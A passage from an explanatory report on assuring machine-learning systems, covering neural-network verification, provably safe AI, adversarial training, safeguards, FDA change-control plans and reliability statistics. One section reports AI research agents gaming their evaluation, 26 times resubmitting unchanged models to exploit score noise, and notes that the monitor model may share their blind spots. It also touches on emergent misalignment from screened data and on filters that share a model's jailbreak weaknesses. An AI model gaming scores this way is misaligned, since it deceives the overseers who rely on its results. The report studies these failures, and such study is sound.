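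These counts are minimums because nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For instance, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. The proposers had already removed most of the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not expose faulty tools. ACT may have found a better method, but its ten incorrect results on other problems are a reason to check the 200 proofs before relying on them. Two other sets do test whether the tools are correct, one using answers known in advance and the other using counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks rarely find them.

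A subtler problem is that many proofs treat numbers as exact, whereas a computer running the network rounds them at every step. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex could not guarantee its own results because it used rounded arithmetic. In the 2026 competition, on a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one problem was both "proved" and "refuted". No tool lost points, presumably because the counterexample violated the property only by the tiny margin that the rules allow. Ladner and colleagues concede that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the software and hardware that run the network. A developer who moves a verified network to a different processor would therefore do well to require proof that the property holds with some margin.

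A stronger safeguard is for the tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. Until then, an assessor who accepts a "proved" result is relying on the tool being correct.

### What the property leaves out

A correct proof covers only the inputs specified in it. Proofs of local robustness apply to small regions around chosen images, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Extending the result to future images requires a statistical argument of the kind used to estimate failure rates. The regions can also be very small. One competition set concerns movements of a robot's camera of as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a shuttle's camera shakes on any road.

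Some proofs cover everything a system can encounter. In one competition's set of 12 control problems, each with two to six variables, the property has to hold throughout the permitted range of states, and the winner settled all 12. This is possible because a few numbers describe the whole state, but nobody has a comparable description of all the images that contain a pedestrian.

Choosing the property is a separate source of error. One of the ACAS Xu properties required that, for a distant and much slower aircraft, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice. It failed in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The mathematics was correct, but the requirement was too strict. A requirement that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds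 and nobody has a reason to check the requirement again.

The sentence classifiers show how far the property being checked can be from its intended purpose. They are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The proof covers a box of such lists, drawn around several rewordings of one sentence. It does not cover the language model, and no one has proved that a new rewording would fall inside the box. Refutations are ambiguous too, because the counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

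Safety also depends on the rest of the system. Correct advice from ACAS Xu prevents a collision only if the aircraft carries it out in time, and Katz and colleagues left that question to later work. Researchers can include the physics in the proof, but they then need a model of it. In the competition's drone problems, a small neural network trained to imitate a quadrotor represents the drone's motion. The 68 proofs of stability therefore apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate, which someone has to establish by measurement.

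General-purpose models are even harder to verify. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and that properties of generated text are hard even to define. Robustness could mean that similar questions get similar answers, but a solver would need a usable definition of "similar". They still favour more verification, and want it extended to the training data and the connections between components.

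### The case for provably safe AI

Max Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* makes a more radical proposal, that developers should stop trying to verify the most powerful networks and not deploy them. Developers would instead use these networks privately to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary software. People would write the specification, AI would write both the code and a proof that the code satisfies it, and a small program would check the proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and Tegmark puts the checker at 300 lines of Python. The people in charge would therefore not need to understand or trust the AI.

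Tegmark reports that AI systems given code and a specification now complete the proof 96 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the AI must also write the code, success ranges from 27 to 82 per cent depending on the programming language. These results are impressive for a technique that once took specialists months, but they all start from an existing specification. They therefore do not measure how well AI can write the specification, which critics consider the hardest part of the job.

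It is unclear whether the important abilities can be rewritten in this way. Tegmark's example, steering a rocket to a space station, probably can be. Recognising a pedestrian may not be, or the resulting program might be as long and opaque as the network it replaced. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent an AI is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export. The success rates above do not test this, because the tasks were already programming tasks. Even a perfect export would need to be checked against a specification, and Huang notes that human experts may be unable to write a complete one for a learned function.

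A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. For the rocket, these would cover thrust, sensor errors and the behaviour of the station. If a valve sticks in a way that nobody wrote down, the rocket may crash even though the proof is valid. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares ways of checking AI-generated code and gives "high modeling cost" as the weakness of formal verification.

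Defenders can fairly answer that this is true of all engineering, and that removing software faults is very valuable even when physical ones remain. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the messaging program Signal, whose specification is mostly mathematical and depends little on the physical world. A verified rule can also limit an unverified network, for example by capping the shuttle's speed regardless of the camera input. The plan looks strongest for functions like these. If a product's whole value lies in open-ended conversation, following the plan would effectively mean not selling it, and the plan gives companies no technical reason to agree to that.

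### When proofs become cheap

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, so the verdict depended on checking programs rather than expert readers.

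AI is also reducing the effort that neural-network verification takes. Two people built Vibecheck over two months, with Claude writing most of it. The tool came second in the competition with no incorrect results, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, which rests on years of published research. If such tools keep improving, developers could repeat the proofs after every retraining. Dolcetti and colleagues describe verification as a resource-intensive step that is tolerable because it happens once for each version of a model. Improved tools may still not be enough for the largest networks, however, since some true properties may have no short proof.

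A checking program can confirm that a proof establishes its final statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could compare it with the precise conjecture mathematicians already have. Safety engineers have no such precise statement of "the shuttle does not hit pedestrians". They might instead prove that the brakes engage within a tenth of a second whenever the detector reports a person, but this would hold even if the detector never reported anyone. An AI told to produce a proof could choose such a weak property because it is the easiest to prove, without intending to deceive anyone, and could produce hundreds of them faster than people could review them.

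*New open tool*, a newsletter post introducing a program named claimcheck, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a proof guarantees and what people wanted. The program has a language model translate the formal property back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the translation with that requirement. This should catch some mistranslations, provided the language model makes few of its own. It cannot detect that the original English requirement was incomplete, for example because it does not mention rain.

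When proofs take less time to produce, an assurance team should use the time saved to have several people examine each property for ways the system could satisfy it and still cause harm, and to measure whether the real brakes, cameras and roads match the assumptions in the proof. Those assumptions can stop being true after the system enters service, so the operator also has to monitor each one.

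## Enhancement: what a fix does to the earlier evidence

When monitoring shows that an assumption in a proof no longer holds, or a search finds a dangerous failure, someone has to change the system. Enhancement covers any such change to the training, the model or the safeguards around it. Huang, who also calls it rectification, lists methods including training on adversarial examples, regularisation (penalising needlessly complicated solutions during training), adding randomness, and detecting inputs unlike those the model has seen.

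The aviation rule requires an airline to correct the deficiencies it discovers, because finding a deficiency doesn't protect passengers unless it leads to a change. The organisation must then assess the change, since a repair can miss the fault or remove it and create another. The repair also alters the system, so all the earlier evidence describes the system as it was before the change.

### What a retrained model inherits

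An engineer who corrects a line of ordinary code can usually trace which functions depend on it and retest those. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the engineer cannot assume that any part of it is unchanged.

Suppose the shuttle's network misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test, and after retraining it misses 8. The new network might detect 7 of the 10 that the old one missed, but also miss 5 that the old one detected. The score has improved, but the operator has no reason to expect those five new failures. Testers look for such failures through regression testing, in which they rerun the old tests on the new version and examine both the total score and every case that used to pass and now fails.

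The kinds of evidence described so far fare differently after retraining:

| Evidence about the old version | What remains after retraining | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Usually most of it, unless the change adds a function or a new kind of input | Review |
| Known failures | The inputs, as a set of regression tests | Run them on the new version |
| Score on held-back images | The images, if nobody used them in the repair | Measure again |
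| Explanations | The questions worth asking | Repeat, with the checks on the method |
| Proofs | The property, but no proof for the new weights | Run the tool again |
| Failure-free hours | A record of the old version | Start counting again, or argue that the new version is no worse |

Proofs used to be among the slowest items to renew, but for small networks such as those of ACAS Xu the best tools now need only minutes. Failure-free hours are harder to replace because nobody can speed them up. If a fleet of shuttles runs for 10,000 hours a year and the developer retrains the network every month, no version runs for much more than 800 hours. The developer could recover some of the lost evidence by running the new network on recordings from the old hours and studying every difference between the two networks' outputs, but a recording cannot show what would have happened next if the shuttle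 had braked earlier. Known faults still need to be fixed, so the practical choice is often to release repairs less often and in larger batches, except when a fault is urgent.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is the standard repair for a network that small changes can fool. It solves one optimisation problem inside another:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*r*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *r*; *θ*), *y*) ]

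Here *θ* is the network's weights, (*x*, *y*) is a training image with its correct label, *r* is a change to that image no larger than *ε*, and the loss *L* grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker's inner problem is to find the permitted change that makes the loss largest, and the developer's outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss small even under that change.

In practice, the training program changes each image in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the total change back to the permitted size after every step. It then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. With ten steps per image, training takes about eleven times the usual computation. The steps may not find the worst permitted change, so the trained model is not guaranteed to withstand a stronger attack.

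Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network considerably more robust on a standard set of small photographs, but raised its error rate on unaltered test images from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. The retrained network misclassified only 0.13 per cent of its training photographs, so the problem was that it generalised poorly to new ones. On handwritten digits, the error rate fell slightly, from 2.4 to 2.1 per cent.

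One common explanation is that a network trained in the ordinary way relies partly on faint patterns that are useful but fragile. Suppose a pedestrian's outline is enough to classify 85 per cent of images correctly, and a faint texture raises this to 95 per cent. If an attacker can erase or fake the texture with tiny changes, adversarial training trains the network to ignore it, and accuracy on ordinary images drops back towards 85 per cent.

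Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often images are attacked. Suppose the ordinary network fails on 90 per cent of attacked images and the retrained one on 50 per cent (both figures are invented). Given the error rates for the photographs, retraining then reduces total errors only if more than about 16 per cent of all images are attacked. That seems far too many for a camera on a quiet road, but it may be realistic for a filter that people constantly try to evade, and a single well-chosen attack could matter more than many random errors.

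Dong and colleagues encountered the problem with a real ground robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. In their other experiments, adversarial training had improved estimated reliability, which takes account of both ordinary accuracy and robustness, but they warn that a loss of accuracy this large can make the system less reliable overall.

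The trade-off persists in current networks. Of the two classifiers of small photographs from the 2026 verification competition, the one trained to withstand larger changes was much less accurate on ordinary images. Average robustness can also hide differences between categories. Huang warns that a network may become robust for inanimate objects while staying vulnerable for a crucial category such as "human", and describes a form of adversarial training that concentrates on the category where the network is least robust. An assessor of the shuttle should therefore ask for separate robustness figures for pedestrians.

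### Safeguards around the model

Developers can instead leave the network unchanged and add safeguards around it, which preserves the evidence about the network. These safeguards might include a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, a filter that blocks unacceptable outputs, or a simpler controller that takes over when the main one's reliability is in doubt. The underwater vehicle's acoustic guidance and its rule about keeping a maximum safe distance are fallbacks of this sort.

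The benefit of such a safeguard depends on the share of the network's errors it catches, which can be lower than the share of unfamiliar images it catches in its own test. Suppose a network errs on 1 image in 1,000 and a detector catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar images in its test. If half of the network's errors occur on unfamiliar images and half on images that look ordinary, and the detector flags 90 per cent of the first group but only 10 per cent of the second, it catches half the errors. The undetected error rate is then 1 in 2,000 images, five times the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the network's error rate by the detector's 10 per cent miss rate in its test.

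Some networks output an estimate of their uncertainty with each answer. In the work Huang describes, wrong answers tend to come with high uncertainty, so the estimate is a useful trigger for a fallback, except when the network gives a wrong answer with low uncertainty. False alarms also limit its usefulness. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images would stop the shuttle about every ten seconds. The developer would have to make the detector less sensitive, so it would miss more real errors.

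Output filters on language models can share weaknesses with the models they guard. If both were trained on similar data, a disguise that gets a harmful request past the model may get it past the filter too. A safety claim that relies on a filter also needs evidence that the filter is running. In the July 2026 incident, the AI Security Institute had switched the usual filters off.

Retraining the model can weaken a safeguard even when the safeguard itself is unchanged. Engineers choose a detector's threshold, or train a monitor to read a network's internal activity, using a specific set of weights. With new weights, the same uncertainty score or pattern of activity may mean something different, so the team has to retest the safeguard together with the model.

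### When a test becomes part of the repair

Suppose the shuttle's developers collect 40 rainy images in which the network misses a pedestrian, add them to the training data and retrain. The new network detects the pedestrian in all 40. It may have learned to handle rain or only memorised those images. Training on 20 of them and testing on the other 20 would have helped the developers tell which had happened.

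A test can lose value when people use its scores to choose between repairs, even if no network ever trains on it. If 150 candidate repairs are equally good, and random error typically shifts a test score by 2 points either way, the highest score will on average be about 5 points too high by chance alone. A developer who picks that repair and reports its score will probably overstate how good the repair is, without being dishonest.

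The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes three kinds of data in its guidance for medical device makers, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Developers use training data to build models, tuning data to compare a few candidates, and test data to estimate the final model's performance. Test data should be independent of the other two sets and should generally come from different sites. Machine-learning researchers often call tuning data "validation" data, but the FDA avoids the word in that sense. Whatever its label, a held-out test set becomes tuning data as soon as someone uses its result to make a choice.

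In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on repairing ten measurable failures in small open language models, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

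The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the repair had closed, then took the geometric mean. If a repair closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 40 per cent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring repair also beat the original model on a further held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about.

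Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading repairs to study further. As they acknowledge, this made it a validation set, so they needed another test. They used Petri, which holds simulated conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. They had not used its results to select anything. The chosen repairs reduced the bad behaviour there too, for almost every failure and conversation length. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just learned the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

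The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers tackled. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and each winning repair had the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent deliberately exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and it was one of these resubmissions. The monitor that approved the agents' code was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots, and 39 is best read as a minimum.

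### Repairs that do harm elsewhere

A repair can succeed on its own test and still damage something else. Chen and colleagues cite consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a request but can entrench bad tendencies the model already has. They rejected any repair that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check can't detect losses that are too small to distinguish from noise, or losses in abilities it doesn't measure, such as translation.

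In a later experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Chen and colleagues had it address all ten failures together, and rejected repairs that significantly worsened any of them or made the model more likely to recognise tests or refuse harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best repair reached an alignment score of 65 per cent using some 2,400 examples, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This score is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models, because the agent was now optimising against Petri itself. Chen and colleagues had kept Petri separate in the earlier work to avoid this problem.

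They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer who repairs a model halfway through training would have to repeat the tests at the end. The method needs a benchmark as its target, so it offers little help with failures that nobody has learned to measure.

Developers can screen new training data to reduce the risk that a repair introduces a fault. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a deliberate stress test at Anthropic, data that passed such a screen could still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Screening is one of several defences the company uses, and nobody deployed the affected models. A clean screen is evidence only about the data, so the developer still has to test the model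 trained on it.

### Deciding in advance what may change

A written list of triggers specifies in advance which evidence developers must renew after each type of change. Developers then don't have to repeat every test after every small change, which would slow repairs or prevent them. The list also avoids case-by-case decisions, in which the person who made the change would often judge whether it was significant. For the shuttle, new weights might require the full set of regression tests and new proofs, a new camera might also require new images, and a new route might require the team to revisit the hazard analysis.

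The FDA has made this approach part of its approval process. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission. A manufacturer can now include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The plan should describe each change, set out how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kinds of patient and accepting images from another make of scanner. All changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA wants them to be few, specific and testable.

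The protocol for each change covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update, and it sets the pass marks in advance. If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer cannot rely on the plan to release it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for those changes. The US aviation regulator is less permissive and treats systems that keep learning in operation as a research problem.

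Agreeing on the pass criteria before anyone sees the results removes much of the temptation to choose a flattering test. But the FDA reviews only the method in advance. The manufacturer produces the evidence for each update and keeps it in its own records, so the public depends on the company to apply its own rules honestly.

One such plan covers Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at the manufacturer, compared the authorised version with an update that also considers age, sex and lung capacity, using the same 300 patients for both. Under the plan, the update had to meet the original performance targets and show that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version.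 This puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whereas the capability check in the language-model study accepted a repair unless the harm was clear.

The update passed. It identified 44.6 per cent of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of the others, up from 86.6 per cent. Those percentages imply that the two versions disagreed on 10 patients and that the new one was right about 8 of them. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time, so the study supports the claim that the new version is better far less strongly than the claim that it is not much worse. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains were not statistically significant.

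They also acknowledge that reusing the patients from the original authorisation study provides weaker evidence than a new independent validation. None of those patients was in the training data, and one reuse probably does little harm. If the company tried many updates on the same 300 people and released the best, it would have the same selection problem as with the 150 repairs. The program uses the old version when a patient's lung capacity is missing, which happened for 29 of the 300. Only 8 of those had the disease, too few to show how well the fallback works. The old network is also half of the new system, so the fallback is likely to repeat some of the new system's mistakes.

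The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had such plans, and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. The share may since have grown, because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. The total number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

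These plans suit a device with a narrow task, where the manufacturer can list the likely changes and state a pass mark for each. They are harder to write for a product built on a general-purpose model, especially if another company supplies the model and decides when to update it. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

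## Reliability: estimating how often the system will fail

A limit in a change plan, or the limit of 1 failure in 2,000 encounters set for the underwater vehicle's classifier, is useful only if someone can estimate how often the system will fail in use. That estimate requires a precise definition of the failure rate and enough evidence to bound it.

### An average over the operational profile

Dong and colleagues measure a classifier's reliability by its probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi:

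pmi = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*

*I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets the input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. *Op*(*x*) is the operational profile, which gives the probability density of *x* being the next input. The integral makes pmi the average of *I*(*x*) over every possible input, weighted by *Op*(*x*), so errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones. If the classifier ran forever on inputs drawn independently from the profile, pmi would be the share it got wrong.

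When inputs fall into a few distinct conditions, the integral becomes a sum. The table shows invented figures for the same classifier at two sites.

| Water | Classifier fails in | Share of encounters, site A | Failures per million encounters, A | Share of encounters, site B | Failures per million encounters, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 80 | 75% | 75 |
| Dim | 1 in 2,000 | 15% | 75 | 15% | 75 |
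| Murky | 1 in 200 | 5% | 250 | 10% | 500 |
| All | | | 405 | | 650 |

The target allows 500 failures per million, so the classifier meets it at site A and misses it at site B. Murky water accounts for only 5 per cent of encounters at site A but more than 60 per cent of the failures. An engineer who misjudges that share of encounters by a few percentage points can reach the wrong conclusion about whether the classifier meets the target, while the same mistake about clear water would have little effect.

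### How many trials without a failure

The most direct way to estimate the rate is to run trials drawn from the profile and count the failures. If the system fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a tester wants to claim, with confidence *C*, that *p* is no higher than a bound *b*. The tester needs enough trials that a system failing at the rate *b* would get through them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

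*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *b*)

For 1 failure in 2,000 and 95 per cent confidence, *n* is 5,990. At this level of confidence, 3/*b* is a good approximation. The 95 per cent means that a system that misses the target would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the system meets its target.

If the tester allows one failure, the chance that a system exactly on the limit passes is (1 − *b*)ⁿ + *nb*(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 5 per cent gives about 9,500 trials, and allowing two failures raises the number to about 12,600. The tester has to choose how many failures to allow before testing starts. A tester who plans 5,990 trials but extends the test to 9,500 after one failure gives the system two chances to pass, which raises the chance that a system on the limit passes from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

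Developers may also want to repair the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a retrained network, because retraining can introduce new failures.

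### Road deaths and a billion hours

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this problem well known.

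Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent lower, they would typically have to drive about 7 billion miles, with about 56 deaths along the way, before the record showed with 95 per cent confidence that they were any safer.

Aircraft engineers face a still harder target, since a failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation, demonstrating this rate through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. In 1993 Butler and Finelli described quantifying the reliability of life-critical software as infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that testing alone could not establish such rates, and nobody has since found a way to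 make it do so.

Simulators can run trials far faster than real time, but the result depends on how closely the simulator matches the world. Engineers can also install two channels so that an accident requires both to fail. If each channel failed independently once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But a shared cause, such as murky water that blinds both sonar and camera, could make joint failures far more common. Ruling this out by testing would take the same 3 billion hours. The remaining option is to use evidence the assessor had before the test began.

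### Adding what the assessor already knows

In Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible failure probability is, and updates it with the test results. Under a uniform prior, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *k* demands without a failure, the probability that the next *m* demands will also succeed is then (*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1). With this prior, software that has handled 10,000 demands without a failure has only about an even chance of handling the next 10,000 without one.

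A prior based on good evidence can support a stronger claim, but few assessors could defend the exact shape of a distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements from them, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors fit these statements, so the method bases the claim on the one that gives the least favourable result.

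Salako and Muhammad calculate how many failure-free demands are needed to support a claim that the next 46 demands will succeed with a probability of about 99 per cent. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits those three probabilities, 46,861 demands are needed, about ten times as many. This prior puts nearly all the probability on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. That rate is the most damaging to the claim because a much higher one would have shown up in the tests and a much lower one would hardly threaten the next 46 demands.

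One failure raises the required number of demands to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst-case prior. With some sets of prior statements, no amount of later success is enough after a failure. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result, which looks absurdly strict for software that has handled almost everything correctly, reflects how little the assessor could justify in advance, and that the remedy is better prior evidence.

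Such evidence can make a large difference. Suppose that proofs and inspections leave an assessor 90 per cent sure that a small program has no faults, with no opinion about its failure rate if it does have some. By a formula that Salako and Muhammad discuss, the worst-case probability that the program will survive as many further demands as it has already survived is 97 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent under the uniform prior. A single failure reduces this worst-case probability to zero. But nobody could honestly be 90 per cent sure that a pedestrian detector never errs, so this benefit is not available for most learned components.

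Researchers who use the method acknowledge that it shifts part of the difficulty to justifying the prior statements. These strongly influence the answer when the target is very demanding, and there is no settled way to turn a proof, a good development process or a record from a similar product into a number. The analysis is also conservative for only one claim at a time, because the worst prior for predicting the next 46 demands is not the worst for bounding the failure rate. The calculation above still assumes independent trials.

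### Trials that resemble one another

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that tests are statistically independent. Besides the probability of failure on each demand, its model includes the probability that one failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, this second probability is 1, and a system that passes the first test passes all the rest. A system with a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing on a demand would then have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests.

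Salako and Zhao take as their target a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, a figure used in assessing a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. If test results are independent, 99 per cent confidence that a system meets this target requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that successive results are positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, this assessor's worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. They prove that it eventually falls even if the assessor thinks the chance of positive correlation is much smaller, as long as it is not zero.

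Even a system that fails only once in 20,000 demands should have failed by the millionth test. If it has not, the tests may all be easy in the same way, or the program that checks the answers may be unable to detect a failure. The result describes a worst case, which an assessor can avoid by investigating those explanations and ruling them out, but not by running more tests of the same kind.

Milder correlation is common. Suppose the underwater vehicle completes its 5,990 encounters in groups of 20, each group at one site on one day, and all the encounters in a group succeed or fail together. The tester then has about 300 independent trials, which support a claim of 1 failure in 100 instead of 1 in 2,000.

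### Building an estimate from small regions

Dong and colleagues propose a different source of evidence for learned components. They test the classifier many times around each known input and combine the results according to the operational profile. Their running example, a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility, has only two classes and two-dimensional inputs, so each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The method has four steps:

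1. Divide the input space into cells. The closest two data points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues chose square cells with sides of 0.004. This gave 250 × 250 cells, none of which could contain collected points with different labels.
2. Estimate how often each cell will occur. A technique called kernel density estimation places a smooth hill over every collected point and adds the hills together. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the share of future inputs expected there.
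3. Estimate the failure rate within each cell by running the classifier on random points inside it. As explained earlier, a cell takes the label of any data in it, and an empty cell takes the classifier's own majority label.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of future inputs, and add up the products.

The table shows the results for the running example and two other artificial data sets.

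| Data set | Error on held-back points | Average cell failure, unweighted | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the running example, most errors occur near the border between the two classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. Weighting by the profile therefore raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent. In the sparse data set, the profile is almost flat, so weighting barely changes the estimate.

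The gap between 0.49 and 1.80 per cent is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the classifier's robustness, meaning that the classifier rarely changes its answer within a cell, and regard the weighted figure as more informative than the test error. But if the held-back points come from the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates pmi, and it is nearly four times as high as the weighted figure. The test set may have been too small to give an accurate rate. Two features of the method probably also lower its estimate. The classifier supplies the "true" label for an empty cell, so an empty cell where it is always wrong counts as perfect. The hills in step 2 are also very wide, with a smoothing width of 0.2, or a fifth of the square's width, which moves weight away from the crowded middle where the errors are.

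The stated uncertainty is doubtful too. For the running example, Dong and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.4899 per cent. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give 0.88 per cent. The printed bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. Both bounds are far below the measured test error.

The calculation of that uncertainty assumes that the errors in different cells' estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues concede is hard to justify. One hill spreads over thousands of cells, so a few unrepresentative data points distort the estimates for all of those cells in the same direction. These errors do not cancel when added up, so the true uncertainty could be much larger than the calculated one.

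Step 2 also depends on data that represent actual use, but developers usually collect balanced training data, with similar numbers of each kind of object. An underwater vehicle might be trained on as many oil barrels as pipes and then encounter a hundred pipes for every barrel. Engineers can correct the profile's weights using records from similar products or expert judgement, and later using images from the vehicle's own camera. These images don't need labels, so the profile is easier to update than the failure rates.

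The assumption that each cell has one true label is most likely to hold far from the border between labels, where errors are rare anyway. A cell that the border crosses has two true labels. If the data collected in that cell include both labels, the method cautiously counts the whole cell as a failure, but it cannot detect the conflict in a cell with no data. The cell size also depends on the data. In the dense set, the closest points with different labels were half as far apart, so the cells had to be half as wide.

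### What is lost when images are compressed

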